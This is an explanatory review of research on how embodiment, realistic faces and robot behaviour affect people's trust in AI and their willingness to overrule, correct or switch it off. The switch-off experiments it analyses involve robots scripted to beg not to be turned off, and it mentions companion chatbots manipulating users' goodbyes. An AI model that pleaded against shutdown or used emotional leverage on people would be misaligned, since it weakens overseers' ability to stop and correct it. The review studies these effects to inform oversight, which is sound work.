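# How embodiment and realistic faces change human oversight of AI and trust in it

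## What do embodiment, oversight and trust mean here, and why might a lifelike form matter?

In research on how people use machines, embodiment is the form a system takes when people interact with it: text, a voice, a face or body on a screen, or a physical machine in the room. Human oversight means watching a system and being able and willing to correct, overrule, stop or report it. Since the 1990s, psychologists and roboticists have studied whether people treat machines as social partners, mostly in experiments with desktop computers and robots. The same question now applies to multimodal AI assistants, which communicate by speech, images or an animated face as well as by text.

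Suppose someone asks an assistant whether a cold remedy is safe to take with their blood-pressure medicine, and it wrongly says yes. The same answer might come as a line of text, in a warm voice, from a realistic face on a tablet that keeps eye contact and nods, or from a robot standing in the kitchen. In each case, the person can read the leaflet in the box and ignore the answer, tell the assistant that it has made a mistake, switch it off, or complain to the company that makes it. If they are less likely to do these things with the robot than with the text, the form has weakened oversight.

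That comparison would not explain why, though. Unlike the text, the robot has a voice, a face, a body, gestures and a place in the room, and any of these could be the cause.

### Looks, voice, behaviour and presence

Co-presence is being in the same room as the machine rather than seeing it on a screen. Human-likeness is how closely a machine's appearance, voice or behaviour resembles a person's, and the three can vary separately. For example, a plain loudspeaker can have a voice that passes for human, a robot with silicone skin can speak in a monotone, and a steel box on wheels can apologise and tell jokes. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (Phillips and de Visser, 2026) points out that researchers have used the label "humanlike" for robots with very different numbers and kinds of human features, which makes it hard to tell which feature produced an effect.

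Anthropomorphism is a person's attribution of human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. It differs from human-likeness, which is a property of the design. The two usually occur together, but people also attribute personalities to plain computers, and they attribute few human traits to some carefully humanlike robots. Phillips and de Visser give the example of a robot with eyes that backs away when someone approaches. One observer concludes that it is frightened, another that it is politely making room, and an engineer may conclude neither. Questionnaires often measure human-likeness and anthropomorphism together. The anthropomorphism scale in the Godspeed series, a set of robot-rating questions, mixes items about how human a robot looks with items about what people attribute to it.

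Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, isolated the effect of co-presence by holding other aspects of embodiment constant. In a simulated drone-warfare task, 135 participants received advice from a life-sized humanoid robot that was either physically in the room or projected at the same size. The robot's physical presence did not change how often participants deferred to it.

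Behaviour is harder to keep constant, because a machine that really converses will respond differently to each person. Many robot experiments therefore use the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person controls a machine that participants believe acts by itself. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, told participants that they were helping to test a new algorithm. The experimenter then left, supposedly to check a data transfer, and controlled the robot from another room. This method gives every participant in a condition nearly the same robot behaviour. Its weakness is that the machine does only what someone planned, so any errors participants see are staged.

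### Four ways to intervene

Stopping means switching a machine off or breaking off its task. Researchers record whether people do this and their hesitation time, which is the number of seconds between being told or allowed to switch the machine off and trying to do it. Overruling means deciding against a machine's advice or refusing its instruction. The opposite is compliance, which means doing what another party asks. Psychologists call it obedience when that party is an authority. Correcting means pointing out or repairing an error. Reporting means telling someone else, such as an employer, the manufacturer or a regulator.

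These are separate behaviours, and a lifelike face could plausibly inhibit some of them and not others. The person with the cold remedy can overrule the assistant silently, by leaving the packet on the shelf. Correcting the assistant means contradicting it directly, which is awkward for someone who feels any social pressure from it. The person can also complain to the company later, away from the machine.

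All four also depend on noticing that something is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking, either by following its wrong advice or by missing what it fails to flag. People can show this bias even when the aid has no face. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes how the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Anyone who claims that a lifelike form weakens oversight has to show an effect beyond automation bias.

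### Trust is an attitude and reliance is an act

Much of this research uses Lee and See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. Reliance is acting on a system's output, and researchers measure it by watching what people do. On Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to rely on it, but people act on that intention only if time, workload and effort allow. For example, an operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it.

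To illustrate the difference, suppose an assistant answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a user follows 76 of the right answers and 14 of the 20 wrong ones.

| | User follows | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Assistant wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |

Over-reliance is following a system when it is wrong, which this user does in 14 of 20 cases, or 70%. Under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right, which the user does in 4 of 80 cases, or 5%. The user takes the advice 90 times in 100 and finishes with 82 correct answers, 76 from following right advice and 6 from rejecting wrong advice. Following all the advice would have produced 80 correct answers, so the user's oversight adds two per hundred questions.

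The 90% agreement rate doesn't show any of this. For this reason, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, warns against using agreement as the only measure. It adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act on that judgment.

There is also no agreed threshold for excessive reliance. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several criteria, which give different results for this user. Reliance is excessive by one criterion because the user accepts advice 90% of the time and the system is right only 80% of the time. Another criterion counts reliance as excessive only when people accept wrong suggestions more readily than right ones, and this user accepts 70% of wrong suggestions and 95% of right ones. A more demanding criterion compares wrong advice on questions the user would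 have got right alone with right advice on questions the user would have got wrong alone. It can't be applied here because the table doesn't record what the user thought before seeing the advice. Holbrook and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people for an answer both before and after giving them the robot's opinion.

If the assistant is given a friendly face and the user's trust rating rises from 4 to 6 on a 7-point scale, the table may not change. Or the user may now follow 18 of the 20 wrong answers, which raises over-reliance to 90%. Or they may follow all 80 right answers and still only 14 of the wrong ones, which is an improvement. The rating is consistent with all three outcomes because it contains no information about which answers were wrong. It also doesn't show whether the user trusts the assistant too much. That depends on what Lee and See call calibration, the match between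 trust and what the system can do. If the assistant had also become right 99 times in 100, the higher rating would be justified.

The evidence suggests that trust ratings are a weak guide to behaviour. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the studies that had measured both trust and dependence and found a quite low average correlation across people. When experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as people's dependence on it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a stronger link, a correlation of 0.425 between questionnaire scores and following an AI's recommendations. That leaves about 82% of the variation in behaviour unexplained, and the questionnaire included people's intentions to rely on the system, which are more closely related to behaviour than attitudes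 are.

Trust and reliance can also conflict. In an experiment from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received feedback rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes students who relied on AI answers despite calling them shallow and prone to invention. They trusted human experts more but used them less. This evidence comes from interviews and think-aloud sessions, which show that the pattern exists but not how common it is. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explicitly treats over-reliance as a behaviour. A programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole has over-relied on the model, however sceptical they felt.

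### Why a lifelike form might weaken oversight

The oldest explanation is the media equation, which Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass set out in a 1996 book of that name. On this view, people automatically respond to media as they do to other people, without believing that the machine is a person. Human brains evolved when only living creatures, and mostly humans, showed rich social behaviour, so a cue such as praise or conversation triggers a social response before people reflect. Researchers also call the idea CASA, for "computers are social actors".

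Its best-known experiment, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer taught participants some facts about American culture, tested them, and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in the next room. Those who answered on the same machine gave more favorable ratings, 5.6 against 4.5. The designers had removed every obvious human cue, so the program had no face or voice and never used the word "I".

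Horstmann and colleagues argue that people are likely to be reluctant to switch off a robot they are talking to, because doing so has no polite equivalent among humans, and more reluctant still if the robot is socially skilled and objects to being switched off. The same reasoning predicts that people will soften their corrections, so a company that collects complaints about an assistant through the assistant itself should get milder complaints than one that collects them elsewhere. Because the social response is supposed to be automatic, reminding people that they are dealing with a machine should not help much.

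The politeness result did not replicate in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023). Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 participants, where the original comparison had about 20, and found ratings of 5.7 in both conditions. Heyselaar's explanation is that computers with any social behaviour were novel in the early 1990s and no longer are. If so, people should also stop responding socially to chatbots and robots as they get used to them. That would help oversight, but the experiment tested only desktop computers, so it cannot show whether this will happen. Heyselaar also allows that people may now assume all computers share data, in which case participants may have been polite on both machines.

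*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), a paper on personalised AI agents, takes the failed replication as support for its view that a bare desktop no longer counts as a social actor. It then asks which additions, such as a name, an avatar or a personality, make it one again. The question is reasonable, but the theory needs a better test, because a successful replication would also have supported it. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out a different limit, which is that the classic experiments used single sessions with fixed-rule computers, while current chatbots remember their users.

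It is also difficult to use the media equation to argue that realistic faces matter. If minimal cues are enough to trigger a social response, a text chatbot already triggers one, and a face may add little. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, a 2014 review, contrasts this position with the view that people feel fundamentally less connected to computers than to humans, and that the agent's "humanness" is what matters. Only the second view clearly implies that each step from text to robot should matter.

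In 2007 Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed a different account, which starts from the user. In their view, people anthropomorphise more when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind, when they need to understand and predict a thing well enough to deal with it, and when they need social connection. A human appearance or voice helps bring that knowledge to mind, and the need for connection is stronger in people who lack it. *Anthropomorphism of Robots* applies the theory to robots, and *Older adults’ social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* applies it to animated AI characters.

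Only the first factor is about form, so the same avatar should affect different users differently. A lonely user should find it harder to switch off than a user with a full social life. The second factor implies that people are more likely to explain a system's behavior by moods and intentions when it is unpredictable, which is also when the system most needs someone ready to stop it.

Researchers disagree about whether any of this is deliberate. Reeves and Nass thought of anthropomorphism as a conscious and tiring belief, distinct from the automatic response they described, whereas Phillips and de Visser describe it as a default way of making sense of the world. *The Influence of Anthropomorphic Cues on Patients’ Perceived Anthropomorphism* separates a mindless form, in which people find a chatbot "friendly", from a mindful one, in which they judge it to be lifelike. The distinction matters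 in practice because a label reading "this is a machine" can correct a mistaken belief but may not change an automatic response.

#### Feeling and agency

Which human traits people attribute to something matters as much as how many. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, collected 2,399 online surveys in which people compared 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet, on 18 mental capacities. The ratings fell along two dimensions: Experience, which includes hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and Agency, which includes self-control, memory, planning and thought. How painful people thought it would be to harm a character correlated much more strongly with Experience (0.85) than with Agency (0.26). How much they thought a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated much more strongly with Agency (0.82)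 than with Experience (0.22).

For oversight, this suggests that people will find it hard to stop a machine that seems to feel, and will blame, and perhaps report, a machine that seems to plan when it misbehaves. A design could produce one effect without the other. Phillips and de Visser cite work in which robots' facial features led people to attribute feelings and moral understanding to them, while arms, legs and hands led people to attribute abilities for physical action. A face should therefore make people more reluctant to switch a machine off than an arm would. However, the correlations are across 13 characters and rest on hypothetical questions. The wish to save a character from destruction, which is arguably closer to the question of switching a machine off than harming a character is, also correlated with both dimensions.

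#### Social presence and Milgram's experiments

Social presence is the sense of being with another social being. It differs from co-presence, because people can feel it on a telephone call and not feel it beside a robot vacuum cleaner. The prediction is that a face, and even more so a body in the room, makes people feel observed, which makes it harder for them to contradict or refuse the AI. Holbrook and colleagues report that several earlier studies found physical robots more persuasive than on-screen agents, but that this result has not replicated consistently.

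The classic evidence that presence matters between humans comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of 1961 and 1962. An experimenter told a volunteer, the "teacher", to give a "learner" an electric shock for each mistake in a memory task, with shocks rising to 450 volts during the session. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. If the teacher wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them to continue. Milgram counted anyone who reached the maximum as obedient.

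In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) pooled 21 of Milgram's variations, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% obeyed to the end. In the best-known version, where the learner cried out from the next room, 62.5% did. Obedience fell to 40% when the learner was in the same room and to 30% when the teacher had to hold the learner's hand to the shock plate. It fell to 22.5% when the experimenter was called away and left only a telephone number. Single conditions had just 20 to 40 participants, and historians have found troubling gaps between Milgram's published account and what took place. Still, the teacher's distance from the learner and distance from the experimenter both remained reliable predictors of obedience in the pooled analysis.

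A machine can take the role of either the experimenter or the learner in Milgram's experiment. If it is the experimenter, people should find a robot in the room harder to overrule than one on a screen. If it is the learner, people should find it harder to hurt or switch off the closer it is to them. Refusing to hurt the learner was the humane choice in Milgram's laboratory, but a person who refuses to shut down a faulty machine is failing to oversee it.

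#### The uncanny valley

None of these accounts covers the possibility that more likeness might backfire, which the roboticist Masahiro Mori raised in 1970. In *The Uncanny Valley*, the authorised translation, Mori (2012) describes people's affinity for a machine as rising with its human-likeness until the machine is almost lifelike, then dropping into eeriness, and recovering only near full likeness. An industrial robot sits near the start of the curve and a toy robot partway up the first slope. A realistic prosthetic hand, cold and limp in a handshake, lies near the bottom of the valley. Movement makes the peaks higher and the valley deeper. Mori mentions a robot built to smile whose expression became creepy when it smiled at half speed.

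Mori's essay presents a hypothesis with hand-drawn curves and no measurements. If taken literally, it predicts that people will find a slightly wrong face easier to switch off than either a cartoon or a flawless face, so oversight would get harder as animation improves. However, affinity is not the same as trust, and even less the same as reliance, since someone can find a face creepy and still take its advice. Mori recommended that designers stop at the curve's first peak, where the likeness is moderate.

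### The case for expecting no effect, or the opposite one

People may also defer to machines because of what communication researchers call the machine heuristic, the rule of thumb that a machine's output is accurate and unbiased because no person produced it. *Machine heuristic* (2024), which developed a questionnaire to measure it, found that people's labels for machines include "expert", "efficient" and "fair", but also "rigid". *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems* describes a related assumption, that an automated system is perfect until one sees it fail.

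If that is what drives deference, a text box is more dangerous than a human face, because a face reminds people of human advisers, who they know make mistakes. In interviews for *When the source is a bot*, about a dozen users of a text chatbot gave explanations of this kind. Even without a lifelike cue to encourage trust, one user did not check the chatbot's references, saying, "It never occurred to me to go into the sources it gave".

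One experiment gave the heuristic only limited support. In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) showed 233 people short factual claims from either a human journalist or an AI news bot. People who believed more strongly in machine objectivity rated the claims as more credible, but ratings did not differ overall between the human and AI sources. They differed only among strong believers, and only in an analysis the researchers ran afterwards.

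The heuristic can also count against the machine. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, distinguish a positive version, the belief that machines are more precise than people, from a negative one, the belief that machines cannot make nuanced judgements. The effect of a face should then depend on the question. Someone asking about a drug interaction wants precision, so a human form may lower their deference or leave it unchanged. But a human face could make bad advice easier to accept when the question calls for judgement, such as whether to forgive a friend.

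## Do people hesitate to switch off a lifelike machine?

Most people will switch off a lifelike machine when they are asked or allowed to, but if the machine begs them not to, about a third may not do it straight away. The evidence comes from five laboratory experiments published between 2007 and 2025, most of them small studies of people at universities.

### Hesitating, then doing it anyway

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) had each participant play the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable face. The robot made clever suggestions to some participants and poor ones to others. It was also either agreeable, asking politely whether it could make a suggestion, or disagreeable, insisting that it was its turn. Participants knew from the start that they would have to switch the robot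 off at the end, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter gave the order over a walkie-talkie, the robot began to beg not to be switched off. As participants turned a dial to switch it off, its speech slowed down, like that of the computer HAL in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

All 38 participants in the analysis switched the robot off. They took an average of 34.5 seconds when it was agreeable and clever, 17.7 seconds when it was agreeable but made poor suggestions, 15.3 seconds when it was disagreeable but made clever suggestions, and 11.8 seconds when it was disagreeable and played badly. Each group had only 8 to 11 people and individual times varied widely, so the 95% confidence interval for the 22.7-second gap between the longest and shortest averages runs from about 3 to 42 seconds. It is fairly safe to say that people took longer to switch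 off the nicer, cleverer robot, but much less safe to say that they took three times as long, the figure that later papers repeat.

This experiment can't show whether begging affects how long people hesitate, because the robot begged every participant. The begging also inflates the measured times. Bartneck and colleagues started timing when the experimenter gave the order, so a participant who let the robot finish speaking before reaching for the dial counted as hesitating.

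### What a plea changes

Horstmann and colleagues varied whether the robot begged to stay on. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week of activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." Nao stayed silent for 42 participants, but told the other 43, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared.

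Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the robot's plea left it on (30.2%), compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it (2.4%). The difference is about 28 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13 to 43 points by Newcombe's method, which is suited to small counts. The plea almost certainly had an effect, but it could have led as few as one extra person in eight or as many as two in five to leave the robot on.

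Pity was the most common reason for leaving the robot on, given by eight of the 14 people who did so. Six did not want to act against its will, three said they had been given the choice, two wondered whether it would carry on interacting, and two were afraid of doing something wrong (some gave more than one reason). Leaving the robot on also did not break any instruction. Participants rated whether the loudspeaker had made a request or offered a free choice, and their answers varied widely, averaging 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 5.

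#### Why friendliness did not help the robot

Horstmann and colleagues also varied the robot's manner. The sociable version told jokes, said it was looking forward to its birthday and claimed to have once eaten a pizza as big as itself. The machinelike version politely recorded each answer and moved on.

People were no more likely to leave the sociable robot on, contrary to what the media equation predicts. Electronics360, a trade news site, gives the number of people in each group who left the pleading robot on, and The Register's *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive* (2018) gives the group sizes. The hesitation times come from the original paper and cover only people who tried to switch the robot off.

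| Robot's manner | Left on after the plea | Mean hesitation after the plea | Mean hesitation without a plea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociable | 5 of 21 | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Machinelike | 8 of 22 | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

One explanation is that people respond more to signs that a machine has a will of its own than to how much they like it. Participants liked the sociable robot more, and those who liked the robot more felt more stress after the switch-off, but liking did not explain how long they hesitated. When the robot kept quiet, switching it off was an ordinary thing to do at the end of a task. All but one person did it, so the robot's manner could make almost no difference to whether people switched it off.

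The other explanation is that the study was too small to detect an effect of the robot's sociability. Among people who heard the plea, 24% left the sociable robot on and 36% left the machinelike one on. The 95% interval for that difference runs from 40 percentage points higher for the machinelike robot to about 15 points higher for the sociable one. The experiment therefore can't rule out a 15-point effect in favour of the sociable robot, which would matter a good deal to anyone designing a household robot.

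#### Why the machinelike robot caused the longest pause

Participants took more than twice as long to switch off the pleading robot if it had earlier been machinelike rather than sociable, the opposite of what Horstmann and colleagues had predicted. They attribute this to the plea clashing with what people had come to expect. People who had spent ten minutes with a robot that politely filled in forms would need a moment to work out what was going on, whereas those who had heard it chat about its birthday would already be used to a machine that talks about its feelings.

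This explanation was proposed after the results were known, but it fits two other findings. The robot's behaviour made no detectable difference to how quickly people with strongly negative attitudes to robots switched it off. Technology enthusiasts, by contrast, took longer when the robot pleaded, and also when it behaved like a machine. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the enthusiasts were curious about what it would do next.

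There are also reasons to be cautious about the 14.4-second average. Leaving out everyone who spared the robot reduces the two pleading groups to at most 16 and 14 people, and those who remain are no longer a random half of the people who heard the plea. The standard deviation in the machinelike group was 15.4 seconds, larger than the mean. Since hesitation times can't be negative, a few people must have waited a very long time and pulled the average up.

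If the explanation is right, a machine's plain manner does not protect people from its plea and may make the plea more striking. Pleas are also easy to add to software. For example, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) used a chatbot modelled on popular companion apps to test replies to users' goodbyes.

### When someone has told them to do it

People in Horstmann's experiment could choose whether to switch the robot off, but supervisors of real machines often have instructions. In two later experiments, a person's instruction conflicted with the robot's request.

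In Spatola's *Switch off a Robot, Switch off a Mind?* (2019), a person asked participants to switch off a robot while the robot protested. Some participants were dualists, who believe that a mind is distinct from the body, so no hardware could have one. Others held the computational view that a mind is the product of processes a robot could in principle run. According to a summary by Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (2024), dualists had more negative attitudes to robots and were more likely to switch the robot off.

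This finding is hard to weigh because, according to Őrsi and colleagues, Spatola reported relationships between variables but no raw counts. Researchers also can't assign beliefs at random, so dualists may have switched the robot off because of their philosophy or because they disliked robots for some other reason. On the ethical question, Bekkers and Ciaunica argue in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine is the Rational Choice* that whether one may unplug an AI that begs to stay on depends on one's metaphysical assumptions.

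Őrsi and colleagues' own experiment is the largest with published counts. They recruited 106 students in Hungary, none of whom had met a humanoid robot before, and told each at the outset to switch the Nao robot off after the task, which involved steering a route across a grid of landscape pictures. As the participant went to switch the robot off, it said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark."

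Seventy-one people switched the Nao robot off, and 35 (33%, with a 95% interval of about 25% to 42%) were recorded as "didn't turn off". According to the paper's abstract, these 35 complied with the robot's request. But under the procedure section's weaker criterion, participants counted as not turning the robot off if they told the experimenter, who was behind a partition in the same room, that they did not want to do it or did not know what to do. The paper does not report how many gave each answer. All 35 switched the robot off after the experimenter assured them that they could do so safely and without harming it.

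The 33% is the share of people who stopped and said something to the experimenter, and some of them may have been asking a question. If Őrsi and colleagues had scored only the final outcome, as Bartneck and colleagues did, they would have reported that everybody switched the robot off. The distinction matters for oversight because uncertainty and reluctance call for different remedies. A person who is unsure needs someone to ask. A sentence of reassurance was enough here, but a person alone at home with a robot may have nobody to ask.

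The robot pleaded with everyone, so this study has no silent comparison group. In Horstmann's silent condition, one person in 42 left the robot on, so the plea was plausibly responsible for most of the 35. But the studies differed in country, language, task and instruction, so one result shouldn't be subtracted from the other to estimate the plea's effect.

Őrsi and colleagues varied the participant's position. Some were the robot's equal, with each guiding the other across the grid, some supervised it, and some only talked to it about a route. The researchers expected equals to leave the robot on more often, but 13 of 38 equals, 10 of 35 supervisors and 12 of the 33 who only talked to it did so, which is no real difference. Position did affect timing. Supervisors who switched the robot off did so quickly, while those who left it on took longer to say so, perhaps because a request from a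 subordinate machine seemed odder to them.

The paper also reports that tension caused by the robot's statement made people less likely to switch it off, but this finding is weaker than it looks. Participants filled in the tension questionnaire after they had decided. Two of its four items asked whether they had been very unsure about turning Nao off and whether they had found it hard to choose between Nao and the experimenter. Someone who had just told the experimenter that they did not know what to do would naturally agree with both, so the scale partly measures the outcome it is supposed to explain.

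The evidence on attitudes is also mixed. A direct comparison showed no significant difference in negative attitudes between people who switched the robot off and people who did not. An effect of attitudes appeared only in a regression that Őrsi and colleagues obtained by trimming a larger model that did not fit.

### An industrial arm that "died"

The machines in the studies above all talked and had a face or a humanoid body. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, used a seven-jointed industrial robot arm with no face or voice. Forty undergraduates sorted screws by size for about two minutes while the arm leaned in, scanned the screws and nodded, apparently following their work. A researcher then asked them to press the power switch to "prevent overheating".

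For half of the participants, the robotic arm's motors all cut out at once, as they do when most robots shut down, and the arm collapsed. For the other half, the arm first folded slowly in on itself, in a movement designed to look like falling asleep. When Oberlender and Erel asked participants to describe the experience, 17 of the 20 who saw the abrupt stop used negative terms such as "lifeless" or "dying", compared with 3 of the 20 who saw the slow one. One participant who saw the arm collapse said, "It was tragic. It was kind of sad." Most of those who saw the slow shutdown said that the arm was resting or going to sleep.

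That is a very large difference for such a small change. But Oberlender and Erel's further claim, that all 40 participants anthropomorphised the movement, depends on generous coding. One neutral description was "It gently returned to its place", which people might also say of a garage door, and one negative description was "I thought it broke down for a moment", which people say of cars. The arm had also spent two minutes behaving as if it were interested in the participant, so the study does not show how people respond to a machine that only performs its task.

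Oberlender and Erel did not record whether anyone refused to switch the arm off or how long they took. Neither measure could have tested the movement's effect, because the movement came after the participant had pressed the switch. Someone who has watched a machine "die" may put off doing it again, but the study did not test this, since nobody had to switch the arm off twice. The gentle version could also backfire by making people hesitate, because participants who saw it rated the arm as more animate, more intelligent and somewhat more likeable, and Bartneck's participants took longest to switch off the robot that was clever and pleasant.

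### Is hesitation empathy, surprise or confusion?

Researchers often treat hesitation as a measure of how alive a machine seems. Bartneck and colleagues reasoned that switching off a robot would not matter to people unless they saw it as alive to some degree, so a delay shows that they see it that way. They did not ask participants whether the robot had seemed alive. Riddoch and Cross (2021) report in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet* that Bartneck later conceded that the assumption had no empirical basis and was meant to stimulate discussion.

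Riddoch and Cross interviewed people who had been told to hit a robot, which is a more drastic act than switching one off. After about ten minutes with Pepper, a 120-centimetre humanoid, each participant put on safety goggles, took a metal mallet and was told that the next task was to hit the robot hard on the head once. The experimenter stopped them once they stood up to do it, and then asked what had been going through their minds.

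Of the 65 people with usable interviews, 30 said they had been processing the task, which they were given without warning after a dull computer exercise. Twenty-five were thinking about the cost of the robot, and 18 were preoccupied with the mallet, which some had assumed was plastic. Thirteen were confused about what the experimenter wanted, 13 worried that the robot might react, and six wondered if it was a joke. Seven spent the time working out how to do the most damage, so a long hesitation does not necessarily indicate empathy.

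Some people also sympathized with the robot. Thirty-three spoke of it as a social presence or as having a gender, emotions or the ability to feel pain, and 16 felt some connection to it. But those who sympathized did not reliably delay or protest. Forty-four people got up without protesting, and 37 said that they had not wanted to hit the robot but thought the experiment required it. So the length of a pause does not necessarily show whether someone cares about the machine.

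Some of this does not apply to an off switch. Switching a robot off is normally free and reversible, so few people should worry about paying for damage, though six of Őrsi's participants did mention a fear of spoiling something. Confusion applies much better, because a plea from a robot is at least as unexpected as a mallet. In Őrsi's interviews, 51 of the 106 participants described surprise and 27 described uncertainty.

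The delays in Horstmann's study also suggest that people hesitated out of surprise. When the sociable robot begged, people took only about a second longer on average than when it stayed silent. People liked this robot more, so its plea should have produced a longer delay than the other robot's if hesitation measured empathy. Pity does appear in the reasons people gave for leaving the robot on. The delay may mostly reflect people working out what is happening, while the final decision depends more on whether they feel sorry for the machine. However, those reasons may overstate pity, because people gave them afterwards and it is easier to write that you felt sorry for the robot than that you froze.

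A better comparison would include a robot that says something equally unexpected but unemotional, such as a warning that it has not finished saving its data. None of the five experiments is known to have included such a robot. If people paused just as long, the delay would have little to do with empathy. Whatever the cause, 14 seconds is a long time to hesitate if a robot arm is moving towards a person. The cause matters for prevention, though, because practice should reduce surprise but may not reduce pity.

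### Pleas, manner and movement, but not faces

Horstmann and colleagues varied whether the robot pleaded and how sociable it was. Bartneck and colleagues varied its intelligence and agreeableness. Őrsi and colleagues varied the participant's position, and Oberlender and Erel varied how the machine moved as it shut down. Spatola compared people with different beliefs. Within each of the four experiments with published designs and counts, all participants met a machine with the same body and the same face, or no face. These experiments therefore did not directly test whether a lifelike appearance makes people less willing to switch a machine off.

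Bartneck's participants were ordered to switch off a begging iCat, and all of them did. Horstmann's participants could choose whether to switch off a begging Nao, which has arms and legs, and 30% left it on. The difference in instructions could easily account for the gap, so comparing the two studies doesn't show whether Nao's body made people more hesitant.

Surveys give some reason to think that bodies matter. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024) varied 11 features of imaginary AIs, and a humanlike physical body was among those that most increased the moral consideration people said they would give. However, the participants were judging hypothetical machines and did not have to decide whether to switch off a real one.

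People also had no good reason to stop any of the machines. Nao had not malfunctioned, given dangerous advice or ignored an instruction, and leaving it on for a few more minutes did no harm. The closest thing to a reason was Oberlender and Erel's remark about overheating. A plea might sway people much less if the robot were doing something dangerous, such as pouring boiling water on the floor. It might sway them more at home, after months with the robot, than after ten minutes in a laboratory.

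No direct replication of these experiments seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, and Őrsi's study is still the closest to one. Horstmann and colleagues proposed repeating their experiment with more and less human-looking robots. The simplest version would use the same plea in the same voice from a humanoid, a plain robot arm and a loudspeaker, and count how many people switch each one off.

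## Is it the look of a machine or its behaviour that makes people spare it?

The evidence is stronger for behaviour than for looks. People are less willing to hurt a machine that protests or sounds as if it is in pain than the same machine when it is silent. The experiments asked people to shock, hit or shake a machine, or to watch someone else reset it. A humanlike appearance may also protect a machine, but researchers have tested that mainly with videos and imaginary dilemmas.

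### A virtual victim, seen or hidden

In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (2006), Slater, Antley and colleagues had 34 people repeat Milgram's task with a computer-generated woman as the learner. All of them knew she was not real. They sat among life-sized 3D projections, read out word puzzles and pressed a button to give her a stronger "shock" after each of 20 wrong answers. Twenty-three people saw and heard her throughout as she complained, demanded to stop and slumped forward after the 19th shock. The other 11 saw her only during a short introduction and then received her answers as text.

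Six of the 23 people who saw the learner stopped early, and none of the other 11 did. Three of the six had only one shock left to give. If the two versions had made no difference, all six would still have fallen in the larger group about 7.5% of the time, so this result alone is suggestive. The researchers excluded another person who saw the learner and stopped after five shocks. Including that person would make it seven of 24. Twelve of the 23 had wanted to stop, compared with one of the 11.

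Skin conductance, which rises when people sweat under stress, was also higher around the shocks among participants who saw the learner. Their average heart rate rose from 70 beats per minute at rest to 74 early in the task and 78 at the end. In the text group, the averages at the same points were 78, 82 and 79. When the learner gave no answer to the 28th question, participants who could see her waited a median of 23 seconds before declaring her wrong, compared with 7 seconds in the text group.

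The hidden learner never protested, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing her from the effect of her objections. Slater and colleagues say they don't know what would have happened if she had typed her protests, or if people had only heard her voice. The two groups' skin conductance was similar during the early shocks, when one group could already see her but she showed little distress. It differed later, which suggests that her protests mattered. She didn't have to look realistic for people to react to her, since nobody could have mistaken her for a real person.

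### The same body behaving differently

In *To kill a mockingbird robot*, Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues (2007) kept the robot's body the same and varied how well it worked. Twenty-five design students spent three minutes guiding a small crawling robot with a flashlight. One version followed the beam, while the other wandered because one of its light sensors was turned down to the minimum. The experimenter then handed the student a hammer and told them to kill the robot, supposedly to stop it passing its "genes" to the next generation. Students hit the robot that followed the beam 3.4 times on average and the one that wandered 9.6 times.

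The number of hits is a poor measure of mercy, so this result may not mean that students were kinder to the cleverer robot. They had to continue until the robot stopped moving and its lights went out, so the count also depended on how hard and how accurately they hit. A single heavy blow could be what the researchers call a "mercy kill". The number of hits did not correlate with the number of pieces the robot broke into, and the level of damage did not differ significantly between the two versions. Students may also have thought that the working robot was more expensive.

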